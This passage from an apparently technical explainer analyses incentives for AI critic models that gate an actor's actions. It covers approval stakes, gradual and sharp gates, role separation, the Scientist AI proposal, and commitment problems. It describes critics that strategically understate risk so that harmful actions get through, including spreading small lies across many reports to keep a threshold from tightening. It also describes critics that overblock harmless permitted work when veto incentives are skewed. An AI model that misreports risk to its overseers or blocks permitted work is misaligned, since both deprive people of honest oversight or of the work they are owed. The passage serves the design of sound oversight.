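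In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had learned to manipulate the principal. Training a predictor against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as the simpler method of cutting the principal's choice out of the gradient. Hudson also made two different predictions from the same network by randomly switching off some of its units, and trained them against each other. This removed the manipulation faster and more completely, possibly because the principal tried a wider range of actions during training. The two predictions differed somewhat, as they would if the critics had different information, but both came from one network with access to the same facts. Hudson leaves a theory for predictors with different information to future work.

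## When the critic gains from approval or refusal

A strictly proper score makes honesty optimal only if the critic has nothing else to gain. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the classical account of what happens otherwise. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the probability of rain and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if it is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the ceremony moves. If the forecaster believes the probability is just below the threshold, exaggerating it loses few points and secures the kickback.

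A critic with an approval stake is in the same position. Write a for the size of the stake, measured in points of the score, and q(r) for the probability that the gate runs an action after a harm report of r. Assume that every action gets a harm label, even a vetoed one, so that the stake is the only problem. A misreport lowers the expected score by the Bregman divergence D(h, r), so the critic picks the r that maximises

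a·q(r) - D(h, r).

An honest report makes the second term zero, but another report may raise the first term by more than it costs.

### A gradual gate

Suppose the gate runs every action with a reported harm probability of up to 0.05 and none above 0.15, with the probability of running falling linearly in between. A critic that believes the probability of harm is 0.1 and reports it honestly gets approval half the time. If it reports 0.09 instead, its expected Brier loss rises by 0.0001 and its chance of approval rises to 0.6. With a stake of 0.002 in approval, the extra chance is worth 0.0002, which is more than the added loss, so the critic gains by understating the risk.

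Wherever the gate slopes, any stake has this effect, however small. A misreport of size d costs d² under the Brier score, while the gain in approval is proportional to d, and for a small enough d the gain is larger. The best report satisfies

r = h + a·q'(r)/G''(r),

where q' is the slope of the gate and G'' is the curvature of the convex function that generates the score. The slope is negative, so the report is below the belief.

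For the Brier score, G'' is 2 and the understatement is a|q'|/2, which is 0.01 in the example. For the logarithmic score, G'' is 1/(r(1 - r)) and the understatement is a|q'|r(1 - r), or about 0.0018 for a stake of 0.002 logarithmic points. The Brier distortion is the same wherever the gate is equally steep. Lovén and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score distorts beliefs near 0 or 1 less than beliefs in the middle.

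Strict properness alone doesn't keep the distortion small. The function G(q) = (q - 1/2)⁴ generates a strictly proper score, but its curvature is zero at 0.5, so the distortion at that belief grows with the cube root of the stake. With a stake of 0.02 and a gate that runs actions with probability 1 - r, a critic that believes the probability of harm is 0.5 would report 0.49 under the Brier score and about 0.38 under the score from G.

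### A sharp gate

With the usual gate at t = 0.1, an honest report on a migration with h = 0.2 leads to a veto. A report of 0.1 gets the migration approved and raises the expected Brier loss by only (0.2 - 0.1)² = 0.01. A critic whose stake in approval is larger than 0.01 therefore does better by reporting 0.1 than by reporting honestly.

The critic lowers its report to t whenever a is greater than (h - t)², so actions with h up to t + √a are approved. The last column of the table gives the designer's average loss from wrongly running the riskiest of these actions, with B = 1 and L = 9.

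| Approval stake | Highest belief that gets through | Designer's loss at that belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 9 |

Beyond that point the critic reports honestly, because lying would lower its expected score by more than it gains from approval. A small stake therefore causes wrong decisions only near the threshold, where each one loses the designer little. With a stake of 0.81, the gain from approval makes up for the score the critic loses by passing a harmful action, even if it puts the probability of harm at 1.

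The designer can narrow the range of beliefs that the critic misreports by multiplying the score. If the critic gains 1 from approval and the designer multiplies the Brier score by 100, that gain equals 0.01 points on the unscaled Brier score. With a multiplier of 10,000, it equals 0.0001 points, and the critic misreports only beliefs between 0.1 and 0.11. No finite multiplier eliminates the range.

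Boutilier notes that keeping the threshold secret helps only partly. If the critic is unsure where the threshold is, a lower report still raises the action's chance of approval, so the critic faces a gradual gate. A critic in training can also learn the threshold from the gate's decisions. Random trials of vetoed actions restore honesty when the score is the only payoff, but they don't solve this problem either. If vetoed actions run 1% of the time, a report below the threshold still raises the action's chance of running from 1% to 100%.

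Training in small steps might not teach the critic to lie. With a stake of 0.04, a critic that lowers its report from 0.2 to 0.15 only loses points, because the gate still blocks the migration. The payoff jumps only when the report reaches 0.1. But if the critic's reports vary randomly during training, some fall below the threshold and earn approval, which pulls the average down. Lovén and colleagues prove that under the Brier score, with Gaussian or similar symmetric noise, training pushes an honest average report towards approval for any positive stake. They also construct exceptions in which cutting the noise off at 0 and 1 makes it lopsided, which can cancel or even reverse this effect.

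### Gains from refusal

The opposite bias arises when trainers penalize the critic for harms but not for needless vetoes. Deducting points for harm does not bias the critic if every action runs, but if a gate can block actions, the critic can avoid the deduction by causing a veto.

Suppose the critic loses b points whenever a permitted action does harm. A veto then avoids an expected deduction of bh, but reporting just above t instead of h lowers the critic's expected score by (t - h)². With t = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the critic blocks every action that it believes has more than a 3.8% chance of harm. With b = 1, that threshold falls to 0.84%. Both critics would block a migration with h = 0.05, even though it would have been worth 0.5 to the designer.

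A fixed bonus for each veto is worse than blame for harm, which at least gives the critic no reason to block an action it considers perfectly safe. A bonus of 0.0025 makes the critic block every action whose risk it puts above 0.05, and a bonus of more than 0.01 makes it block every action, including those it knows are harmless. This happens because the threshold is so close to zero that the penalty for exaggerating a risk of 0 to just above 0.1 is only 0.01.

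A critic's interest in the decision does not distort its report if its expected gain from approval changes sign at the threshold t. A payment of t - y for each action that runs meets this condition, so adding it to the Brier score leaves the honest report best. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to choose experts whose interests match their own or are small by comparison.

### How many outcomes expose a distortion

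A designer who suspects a distortion can compare the reports with the frequency of harm. Suppose the critic always reports 0.1 and the designer wants to know whether the real risk is 0.1 or 0.2. The obvious test counts the harms and raises an alarm if their frequency is above 0.15. Lovén and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, to show that a distortion of size d takes at most about

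2 ln(1/e)/d²

labelled actions to detect, where e is the acceptable rate of both false alarms and misses. With e = 5%, about 600 actions are enough for d = 0.1, about 2,400 for d = 0.05 and about 60,000 for d = 0.01. They also prove that no test can do better than the order of 1/d², as long as the reports stay away from 0 and 1.

For risks as low as 0.1 and 0.2, the bound is higher than necessary, and a normal approximation gives about 130 actions instead of 600. But if the real risk is 0.2, about 26 of those 130 migrations will be harmful. The test also needs more actions when the distortion varies. With a stake of 0.01, a critic can report 0.1 when it believes the risk is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2. If these beliefs are evenly spread, the average gap between belief and report is only 0.05, and the bound rises to 2,400 actions.

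A report of 0 is much easier to refute, because a single harm is enough. If the real risk is 10%, there is a 95% chance of at least one harm within 29 actions.

The designer can get an earlier warning from the reports. A critic with a stake sends many reports exactly at the threshold t, whereas honest reports would usually be spread smoothly around it. Lovén and Tarkoma describe a test of this kind for several reporters who answer at the same time. The test needs no outcomes, but the designer has to know how honest reports would be distributed. It also doesn't identify which of the actions reported at 0.1 are too dangerous to run.

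### Paying the stake back

Boutilier subtracts the critic's stake from its payment. If approval is worth *a* to the critic, the designer deducts *a* whenever the action runs. The gain and the deduction cancel, which leaves the proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that keeps an expert with a stake in the decision honest is a proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision its report causes. The expert doesn't need to know the threshold beforehand, as long as it can check afterwards which decision the designer made.

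The remedy requires the designer to know the stake. If the designer's estimate is off by δ, a stake of size δ remains, and under the Brier score the critic misreports by at most √δ. An error of 0.0004 allows a misreport of up to 0.02. Boutilier also shows that the score needs strong curvature only near the decision boundaries, because a misreport elsewhere rarely changes the decision.

Lovén and Tarkoma consider a designer who cannot make this deduction. Training may have fixed the model's rewards before the designer builds the gate, and a model has no budget to pay a charge for approval. The designer then has to keep the stake out of the critic's training or adapt the gate to the stake.

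### Role separation

Lovén and colleagues derive role separation from a problem with agents that report on themselves. Such an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its risk honestly and get approval every time, if some of the most useful actions exceed the threshold. They call this the *behavioral credibility trilemma*. Their Proposition 37 gives up the third aim and protects the second by moving the report to a separate critic. It assumes that:

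1. the gate runs an action exactly when the harm report is at most t;
2. the actor always proposes the action with the highest task reward;
3. the critic observes the true harm probability of that action, and the designer does not;
4. training rewards the critic only for -(r - h)², with no term for approval;
5. the system drops vetoed actions.

Let m be the share of tasks whose best action has a risk above t. Under these assumptions, every report is honest, the actor still proposes the best action for each task, and the gate runs a share 1 - m of the proposals. The reward from completed tasks falls short of its maximum by at most m times the largest reward for any single task.

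The critic's payoff has a unique maximum at r = h, and the critic knows h, so it reports h. The gate then blocks exactly those actions whose real risk is above t. By assumption, the actor proposes the best action. Only the blocked tasks earn nothing, and each loses at most the largest reward.

Take the earlier mix of 80 edits with a 2% risk and 20 migrations with a 20% risk, and count a harmless completion as a benefit of 1 and a harmful one as a loss of 9. With t = 0.1 the gate blocks the 20 migrations, so m = 0.2. The designer gives up an expected benefit of 20 × 0.8 = 16 and avoids an expected loss of 20 × 0.2 × 9 = 36. At the right threshold, the lost task value is always smaller than the harm avoided.

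The proposition's claim of full helpfulness is weaker than it sounds, because it credits the actor for the best *proposal* even when the gate blocks it. It also assumes the actor's behaviour instead of deriving it. An actor that earns a reward only when its action runs has reason to replace the migration that has a 20% risk with a smaller one that has a 5% risk. The designer may well prefer this, since part of the task gets done. But the reward also encourages the actor to look for scripts whose danger the critic misses.

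The separation removes the critic's reason to understate the risk, so honesty no longer depends on catching lies. The designer needs neither the hundreds of labelled outcomes for a detection test nor a mechanism that enforces truthful reports. The critic must still know the risk precisely, and vetoed actions must not distort its training.

### Moving the bar

The designer can also leave the stake in place and make the gate stricter. Suppose the stake is 0.0025 and the designer wants to run exactly the actions with a risk of at most 0.1. Under the Brier score, the critic will understate a risk by up to √0.0025 = 0.05 to get approval, so the designer lowers the approval threshold for reported risk from 0.1 to 0.05.

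| Belief | Cost of reporting 0.05 | Best report | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | none needed | 0.03 | runs |
| 0.07 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | runs |
| 0.09 | 0.0016 | 0.05 | runs |
| 0.11 | 0.0036 | 0.11 | blocks |
| 0.2 | 0.0225 | 0.2 | blocks |

Every action gets the right decision, even though the critic misreports all beliefs between 0.05 and 0.1. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every strictly proper score. The new bar is the report r₀ below t at which

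D(t, r₀) = a,

so that a critic whose belief is exactly t loses as much by lying as it gains from approval. A critic with a lower belief finds the lie cheaper, and one with a higher belief finds it too expensive. The bar depends only on the score, the threshold and the stake. The designer doesn't need to know how common risky actions are.

Under the Brier score the bar is t - √a, and a report can't be below 0, so the method works only if a is at most t². With t = 0.1, the largest stake it can handle is 0.01. If the stake is 0.04, even a critic that believes the probability of harm is 0.2 will report 0 to get approval, and no bar can prevent this. Serious harms require a small t, which makes the limit very strict. With t = 0.001, the largest stake is one millionth of a Brier point.

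The logarithmic score has no such limit. A critic that believes 0.1 and reports 0 has an infinite expected loss, so there is always some report above 0 that lowers its expected score by exactly as much as approval is worth. With t = 0.1, a stake of 0.04 logarithmic points puts the bar at about 0.036, a stake of 0.5 puts it at about 0.00026, and a stake of 1 puts it at about 0.0000018. Few critics could distinguish risks as small as the last two. If the designer restricts reports to at least 0.001 to avoid infinite losses, the limit returns, at a stake of about 0.37.

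When the stake is too large for any bar to work, Lovén and Tarkoma suggest approving only some of the actions that get the lowest report. With the Brier score, t = 0.1 and a stake of 0.04, the gate would run one in four actions reported at 0 and block everything else. This lowers the expected gain from approval to 0.01, so only critics with beliefs of at most 0.1 report 0. The reports again separate safe actions from unsafe ones, but three quarters of the safe actions don't run.

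### Errors in the estimated stake

If the designer misjudges the stake, the bar will let through too many actions or too few. With a bar of 0.05 and a stake of a, actions get through up to a belief of 0.05 + √a. A designer who assumes a stake of 0.0025 therefore expects a cutoff of 0.10. If the stake is actually 0.0064, actions with a risk of up to 0.13 run, and if it is 0.0004, the gate blocks every action with a risk above 0.07. Lovén and Tarkoma list this reliance on a known stake among the features of their model that don't transfer easily to deployed systems, because the stake depends on how the model was trained and the overseer may not know it.

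The stake may also differ between actions. If approval is worth 0.0004 for an edit and 0.0064 for a migration, a single bar of 0.05 allows edits with a risk of up to 0.07 and migrations with a risk of up to 0.13. Lovén and colleagues note that their version of the result requires the same stake for every action near the threshold, and that sometimes no single bar sorts all actions correctly. A designer who can tell the types of action apart could set a separate bar for each.

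Even a perfectly chosen bar leaves the reports distorted. This matters only if the reports are used outside the gate, for example to set an insurance premium or combine several critics' forecasts. Averaging doesn't remove an understatement that all the critics share. Suppose 1,000 permitted actions each have a risk of 0.08 and the critic reports 0.05 for all of them. Anyone who adds up the reports will expect 50 harms, but about 80 will occur. No formula can recover the original beliefs, because the critic reports 0.05 for every belief from 0.05 to 0.1.

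### Why the best gate is not a straight line

A gate whose approval probability falls linearly as the reported risk r rises would avoid this loss of information. Under the Brier score, it shifts every report by the same amount, as long as the shifted report stays above 0. If the gate approves actions with probability 1 - r and the stake is 0.02, every critic understates the risk by 0.01, and the designer can correct this by adding 0.01 to each report.

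But this gate makes bad decisions. It runs a migration with h = 0.2 about 81% of the time and blocks one with h = 0.05 about 4% of the time. The designer wants to run every action with h below t and block every action with h above t, but on a straight line the probability of approval changes too gradually with h to do that.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove this for every strictly proper score. A gate that sorts actions perfectly must give no chance of approval to any report above t. Otherwise, a critic whose belief is very close to such a report could send it, lose almost none of its expected score, and get a dangerous action approved. A straight line that is zero from t to 1 is zero everywhere, so a straight-line gate that meets this requirement approves nothing. Perfect sorting is possible when the stake is small enough for the adjusted bar to work, so the best gate is then never a straight line.

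The designer thus creates the distortion by choosing the best gate. A gate that ignores the report would keep the critic honest but offer no protection.

The best gate can lower the approval probability gradually, as long as the slope is steep enough. In the example with the bar at 0.05, the gate can run everything up to 0.05 and then lower the approval probability in a straight line to zero at 0.075. This slope of -40 is the gentlest that still sorts perfectly. Lovén and Tarkoma show that if the slope is slightly too gentle, the designer's loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth.

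### A predictor without goals

Role separation removes one reward from the critic's training. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a more ambitious plan by the research organisation LawZero to build a predictor with no preferences about what happens in the world. In this design, a generator proposes ideas and explanations, and an estimator gives probabilities. The estimator's approval controls what the generator can do, much as a critic controls an actor. The generator may produce misleading arguments, because the system relies on the estimator to judge them neutrally.

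The central requirement is *consequence invariance*, which means that neither the trained estimator nor any update during its training may depend on what effects anyone might want its predictions to have. This rules out both ordinary reinforcement learning on those effects and training the estimator to plan for its future accuracy. Each training signal may concern only the accuracy of the answer to the current question.

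Besides an explicit stake in approval, this condition rules out scoring every veto 0, because the critic's reward would depend on what the gate did with its report. On a strict reading, it also rules out training on labels that exist only if the gate let the action run. Labels from a fixed log, or from running every script on a copy of the database, would be easier to reconcile with the condition.

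Fornasiere and colleagues also treat some changes to the score as preferences. In their view, a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic score has no goal, but doubling the weight on one class gives it one. By this standard, multiplying the critic's loss by five whenever harm occurs gives the critic a built-in preference for avoiding missed harms.

Predictions that affect their own outcomes complicate the plan, because a good estimator has to understand such effects without learning to exploit them. The proposed solution is to ask the estimator how likely an event would be if the estimator gave a particular answer, and to repeat this for different answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate replies to such questions is an open problem.

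The two proposals also have different kinds of support. Proposition 37 is a theorem, but it assumes that the critic knows the risk and that training has removed the stake. *The Scientist AI* is a non-technical overview of work in progress. It argues that a randomly initialised network is unlikely to have coherent goals and that an ideal predictor has none, so the danger is that the network picks up goals during training. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this, but the support for that is still an argument about training, not a measured result.

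### How a stake can return

A designer may separate the roles and still give the critic a stake by accident, most simply through a shared bonus. If the actor and the critic each get 0.5 points for every completed task, the critic has an approval stake of 0.5. At a gate with t = 0.1, it will then pass actions to which it assigns up to an 81% chance of harm.

A learned reward can have the same effect without an explicit term for approval. Language models are often trained with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will rate highly. Lovén and colleagues analyse training that combines such a model with the Brier score. If the reward model rates confident answers higher, it acts as a hidden gate, and the best report shifts just as it does with a visible one. Suppose the average rating falls by 0.2 as the harm report rises from 0 to 1, and the rating has a tenth of the Brier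 score's weight. The critic then understates every risk by 0.01, and by more if the rating has a larger weight.

Shared weights are a subtler problem. Suppose one network produces both the proposal and the harm report, and the actor's reward depends on approval. If training credits this reward to both outputs, the network maximises a·q(r) - D(h, r) as before, even if the designers call the outputs "actor" and "critic". This can easily happen when a language model writes the proposal and the report as a single text and receives one reward for it.

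The designer can apply the reward for approval only to the proposal. The report then gets no direct reward for approval, but training on proposals still changes the layers that both outputs use. If the network is flexible enough to adjust the report separately, training with the Brier score moves the report back to the critic's belief. If not, training trades off good proposals against accurate reports, and the reports may be too high or too low. Separate networks avoid this conflict, but the critic then needs its own access to the actor's information about the action.

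Even with separate networks and separate rewards, the designer's choice of which critic to deploy can reintroduce a stake in approval. Suppose twenty critics have similar Brier scores, and the designer picks the one whose system completes the most tasks. Understating a risk of 0.15 as 0.1 raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.0025, which is hard to detect in a short test, but it turns a veto into a completed task. The selection therefore favours critics that understate risks near the threshold, even though none was rewarded for approval during training. To avoid this, the designer has to choose the critic on accuracy alone.

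## What has to be committed to, and by whom

The score, the gate and the rule of choosing critics on accuracy alone each keep reports honest only if the designer sticks to them. People use *commitment* to mean three different things: the designer fixes the score and the gate before any report arrives, an outside party forces the reporter to be honest, or the designer keeps approval out of the critic's reward for as long as the system is in use.

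### The designer moves first

In a *Stackelberg game*, one side commits to its move first and the other responds. Here the designer leads by announcing the score and the gate, and the critic follows by choosing its reports. Lovén and colleagues assume this order, as do Lovén and Tarkoma.

A critic rewarded only for accuracy will send the same report whether the designer chooses t before or after reading it. But the designer must not change the scoring rule. If the critic expects the designer to multiply the Brier loss by five after a harm, it will report about 0.56 when it believes the probability of harm is 0.2, whatever rule the designer announced.

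A critic with an approval stake responds to the gate as well as the scoring rule, so the designer has to commit to both. Suppose the stake is 0.0025 and the threshold is t = 0.1, which gives an adjusted bar of 0.05. The critic reports every belief from 0.05 to 0.1 as 0.05, so it never sends a number between the two. If the designer decides only after reading each report, a report of 0.07 is tempting to allow, because running an action with a 7% risk looks worthwhile. But once the critic expects reports of up to 0.1 to pass, it will report beliefs of up to 0.15 as 0.1, and dangerous actions will run. The adjusted bar therefore works only if the designer refuses reports above 0.05, including those below 0.1 that look safe.

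Lovén and Tarkoma show that only the position of this bar depends on the designer moving first. If both sides move at once, the gate is still not a straight line in any equilibrium, although an equilibrium then needs extra conditions to exist.

In practice, the side that changes more slowly leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a decision-maker can lead or follow by choosing how often it updates its rule. Suppose the designer adjusts the gate daily, but a vendor retrains the critic only every three months. If the designer lowers the bar from 0.05 to 0.04, the critic will still report 0.05 for every belief from 0.05 to 0.1 until it is retrained, and the gate will block all those actions. After retraining, the critic will report 0.04 instead, and beliefs of up to 0.09 will get through.

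A designer can benefit from following, and the same paper gives examples of common learning problems in which both sides prefer the agents to lead. A designer who finds that a critic understates every risk by 0.03 can lower the gate from 0.1 to 0.07, as long as the critic still gives safe and dangerous actions different numbers.

### A threshold that reacts to earlier reports

A designer might keep the announced threshold this month but change it next month. Suppose the critic reports on the usual 80 edits with a 2% risk and 20 migrations with a 20% risk, and each approval is worth 0.0004 Brier points to it. With t = 0.1, the critic gains from understating its belief only when that belief is between 0.1 and 0.12. None of the 100 actions is in that range, so the critic reports honestly, and its average report is 0.056.

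Next month the actor will propose 20 scripts, each with an 8% risk of harm. The designer has promised to leave the gate's threshold t at 0.1. But if this month's average report is above 0.05, the designer will expect the repair team to be overloaded, raise the estimated loss L from 9 to 19, and lower t to 0.05. The gate would then block the 20 scripts, because the critic would lose 0.0009 points by reporting 0.05 instead of 0.08 and gain only 0.0004.

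The critic can prevent this by lowering each of this month's 100 reports by 0.006. It loses 100 × 0.006² = 0.0036 points in total, while the 20 approvals next month are worth 0.008. The loss is small because it grows with the square of each misreport, and the critic spreads the lie over many reports. The lie is also hard to detect, since the bound from Hoeffding's inequality rises to about 166,000 labelled actions for detecting a distortion of this size.

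The designer has to commit to not changing the threshold in response to the critic's reports. Announcing the change in advance doesn't help, because the critic responds to the link between its reports and the later threshold. The commitment makes the reports honest, but it also prevents the designer from using them to protect the repair team. A better option is to base the threshold on the number of repairs in the queue, which the critic does not report.

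*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) gives a general theory of designers who can commit to the terms of the current period but not to those of later periods. An agent may then misreport because the designer cannot promise to ignore what the report reveals. The paper credits Bester and Strausz (2001) with the first general analysis of this problem. Designers with full commitment can rely on the *revelation principle*, which says that for any scheme, there is one with honest reporting that achieves the same outcome. Designers with only short-term commitment cannot rely on it, so the paper develops a replacement.

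Repeated dealings can also discourage a designer from breaking promises. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a principal contracts with many agents, and if it breaks its promise to agents who have revealed their information, all future agents withhold theirs. In the example, breaking the promise gives the designer a one-time saving of 12, because each of the 20 blocked scripts would have lost 0.6 on average at L = 19. Honest reports on the usual mix save 20 every month by stopping the risky migrations, so a designer who expected to lose those reports for good would keep the promise.

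This deterrent works only if critics react to the designer's record. Human experts may do so, but a trained critic would learn to do so only if its training included broken promises and its reward covered later rounds. If the critic's reward for each report is only that report's score, next month's threshold doesn't affect it, and the problem disappears.

Repeated play might also discipline the critic. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that a credible threat to withdraw autonomy after detecting a distortion would make approval worth less to the agent today. They do not work out the equilibrium, and the threat is weak against small distortions, which take a long time to detect.

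### Forcing the reporter to be honest

Lovén and colleagues' *commitment theorem* is their alternative to role separation. It concerns a single agent that both acts and reports. Before any report arrives, the designer fixes the gate, a rule for passing tasks to a delegate, and a list of permitted actions for each situation, which they call a *feasibility map*. The agent must then follow this policy:

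1. If the best action for the task is on the list and its harm probability is at most t, run it.
2. Otherwise, hand the task to the delegate.
3. In either case, report the true harm probability of the best action.

By the theorem, the system then carries out the best action for every task, and every report is honest. The agent acts alone on every task whose best action is listed and below the threshold. Suppose the list leaves out five of the 80 edits because they touch billing code. The agent then handles the other 75 edits, and the delegate handles those five and the 20 migrations.

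The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Under *competent delegation*, the delegate carries out the best action with the same expected reward as a perfectly informed agent. Under *enforced commitment*, a verifier blocks or voids any departure from the policy. Honest reporting is part of the policy, so the theorem assumes honesty, whereas role separation derives it from the critic's reward. Lovén and colleagues say this explicitly. Without enforcement, an agent whose stake is larger than (h - t)² would gain by lying.

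A verifier can easily check whether an action is on the list, for example by looking at which files it changes. Checking that r = h is much harder, because only the agent observes h. A verifier that knew h for every action could run the gate itself, so the designer would not need the report. A verifier that enforces only the list stops unlisted actions whatever the agent reports, but the agent can still understate the risk of listed ones.

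The theorem holds for any list, even one that permits everything, and a shorter list only sends more tasks to the delegate. A short list is useful in practice because it limits the damage if the agent gets away with lying.

Delegation makes the system safer only if the delegate can do something the agent can't, such as repairing the script for a blocked migration. A delegate that runs the migration unchanged prevents no harm. Lovén and colleagues warn about reviewers who rubber-stamp uncertain cases. When the delegate's competence falls, helpfulness falls in proportion to the share of tasks delegated. If all tasks are worth the same and the delegate achieves 60% of the possible reward, delegating 25% of them loses 10% of the total, and delegating half loses 20%.

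Training can provide weaker enforcement. Reinforcement learning for language models often penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. If the reference reports honestly and stays fixed, a strong penalty limits how far reports can drift, so Lovén and colleagues describe the penalty as a soft commitment device. But some training methods replace the reference after each round. If each round lets the average report drift by 0.005, ten rounds could move it by 0.05.

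### What a reporter would commit to by choice

A reporter with an approval stake wouldn't choose to commit to honesty. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that once the gate is fixed, the reporter's average payoff is a sum with a separate term for each belief. The report for one belief doesn't affect the other terms. So the best policy the reporter could commit to is sending its best misreport for each belief, which it would do without committing.

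Suppose half of all migrations have a 5% risk and half have a 20% risk, with t = 0.1 and a stake of 0.04. Ignoring the part of the Brier loss that no report can avoid, the critic earns an average of 0.02 points with a policy of honest reporting and 0.035 with a policy of reporting the 20%-risk migrations at 0.1. The critic earns the same amounts if it announces the policy beforehand.

If the reporter commits *before* the designer sets the gate, the result is *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a sender commits to a way of disclosing information and a receiver who knows this policy takes the action that looks best. Suppose a vendor that benefits from approvals fixes the critic's reporting policy before the designer tunes the gate to it. The vendor makes the critic report 0.1 for all the 5% migrations and half of the 20% migrations, and 0.2 for the rest. Migrations reported at 0.1 then have an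 average risk of exactly 10%, so the designer has no reason to refuse them. Three quarters of all migrations run, compared with half under honest reporting.

The critic in this example is perfectly calibrated, but the designer gains nothing from its reports. Honest reports would gain the designer 0.25 per migration on average. Under the vendor's policy, the loss on the risky migrations cancels the gain on the safe ones, so the designer would do just as well by blocking every migration. The policy raises the average Brier loss by only 0.00375, so the vendor prefers it to honesty if each approval is worth more than 0.015 points.

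In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2024) find that, with finitely many states and actions, a sender generally gains nothing from commitment exactly when it has an optimal policy that always sends the same message in the same state. The vendor's best policy doesn't meet this condition, because it gives different reports to equally risky migrations. Without a binding commitment, the vendor would want to report all the risky migrations at 0.1. The migrations reported at 0.1 would then have an average risk of 12.5%, and the designer would stop accepting that report.

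Kamenica and Lin apply the same result to schools. A school that values commitment to a grading policy necessarily prefers to grade unfairly. They also show that with two possible actions, such as running and blocking, commitment is worthless for at least a quarter of all preference profiles.

The vendor may not have to commit to how the critic reports. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that a sender can reach the same best payoffs as in persuasion by privately randomising over enforceable payment contracts. A designer who buys a critic therefore has to examine any payments the vendor promises as well as the model.

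### Keeping approval out of the critic's reward

With role separation, the critic doesn't have to promise anything. The designer has to ensure that approval never affects the critic's reward, including through decisions to retrain or replace it. Suppose the designer replaces any critic that vetoes more than 15% of actions. An honest critic vetoes the 20 risky migrations in every hundred actions, so it is replaced. A critic that reports 0.1 for five of them vetoes only 15 and is not replaced. Its average Brier loss is only 0.0005 higher than the honest critic's, but the designer loses 5 in value on every hundred actions.

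A high veto rate may be due to an overcautious critic, a careless actor or a threshold that is too low. The designer can check the critic by looking at the outcomes of vetoed actions that ran in random trials. If about 20% of the actions it gave a 0.2 probability of harm did cause harm, the critic is right, and the designer should change the actor or reconsider the threshold.

Even replacing critics based on their accuracy can distort their reports. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) studies a learner that combines forecasts from several experts and evaluates the experts as it goes. Experts who care about their influence in the next round may misreport to increase it.

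Suppose two critics have equal weights. After each label, the designer multiplies each weight by e^(-5 × Brier loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. One critic always reports 0.5, and the other believes the risk of harm is 0.2. The second critic's expected weight in the next round is 0.618 if it reports honestly, but 0.627 if it reports 0.05. If harm occurs, even the honest report would leave it with a weight of only 0.12, so it has little more to lose by understating the risk.

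*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that two standard families of update rules are not incentive-compatible, and that one remedy is to make the new weight a linear function of a proper loss. In the example, the designer could set the second critic's new weight to 0.5 plus a quarter of the difference between its rival's loss and its own. The critic's expected weight would then be 0.5225 if it reported honestly and 0.5169 if it reported 0.05.

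Critics may also compete to be selected in rounds further ahead. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) allows experts to value selection in any later round. The paper shows that the designer can check each future round separately, because if honesty gives an expert its best chance of selection in every round, it also maximizes any weighted sum of those chances.

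Keeping other incentives out of the critic's reward is harder when two organisations share the designer's role. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the party that sets the score in training is often not the one that grants approval. A company that buys a critic controls approval but may have to take the vendor's word for how the critic was trained. If customers cancel subscriptions because the critic vetoes too much, the vendor has a reason to prefer a critic that approves more.

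An honest critic also makes it easier to serve several customers, because one can use a threshold of 0.1 and another 0.01 without telling the vendor. A critic with a stake in approval learns to aim its reports at one threshold, so they may not suit customers who use a different one.

### Overrides and cancelled trials

People inside the organisation may have their own reasons to ignore a veto. Suppose a manager gets the full benefit of 1 from a harmless migration but bears only a third of the loss of 9 from a harmful one. On average, running a migration with a 20% risk of harm gains the manager 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2 but loses the organisation 1.

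Overrides can also bias the critic when the designer retrains it on their outcomes. Suppose engineers examine 20 vetoed migrations with an average risk of 20%, find eight that are completely safe, and run only those. The new labels will all be harmless, while the other twelve migrations have an average risk of 33%. If the critic lacks the information the engineers used, it will learn to report too little risk for the whole group. The designer therefore has to keep labels from overrides separate from labels from random trials.

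Random trials are tempting to cancel because the critic has already made its report by the time a trial is due, so running the migration can't make that report more honest. The designer gains a label but expects to lose 1 if the risk is 20%. Staff are also most likely to cancel the trials that look most dangerous, which can weaken the incentives more than cancelling at random.

If they cancel every trial with a report above 0.5, such a report always scores 0, so the critic once again does best by blocking every action whose outcome is uncertain.

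An automatic lottery that staff can't cancel would avoid this, provided the designer is willing to run the actions it selects. For actions that nobody would run even as a trial, the designer needs a payment that doesn't depend on trials, such as the t(1 - t) bonus.

### After training ends

A deployed critic usually has fixed weights, so a promise to apply the Brier score in deployment has no effect on its reports until it is retrained. Its reports depend on the score its trainers used. That score also does not correct the critic when it evaluates unfamiliar actions.

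Lovén and colleagues distinguish these two stages. Their main theorems describe an agent's best report under a gate, however developers trained the agent. To draw conclusions about training methods, they also assume that training approximately maximises the stated payoff. They cite empirical support for this assumption but say that nobody has proved it for all training methods. A deployed critic's honesty also depends on whether what it learned carries over to new actions.

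A language model with fixed weights can still adapt to what it reads. If the critic sees complaints after every veto in a long session, it may begin to report less risk. Lovén and colleagues suggest a model could learn to inflate its confidence in this way within a single episode, but they say no theory of such learning exists yet. The designer can remove this influence by showing the critic each action in a fresh session, without the gate's earlier decisions.

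### The two routes compared

| | Enforced commitment | Role separation |
|---|---|---|
| Why reports are honest | A verifier blocks or voids any departure from the policy | Honesty earns the critic its highest reward |
| Who must be trusted | The verifier and the delegate | Everyone who trains, selects or replaces the critic |
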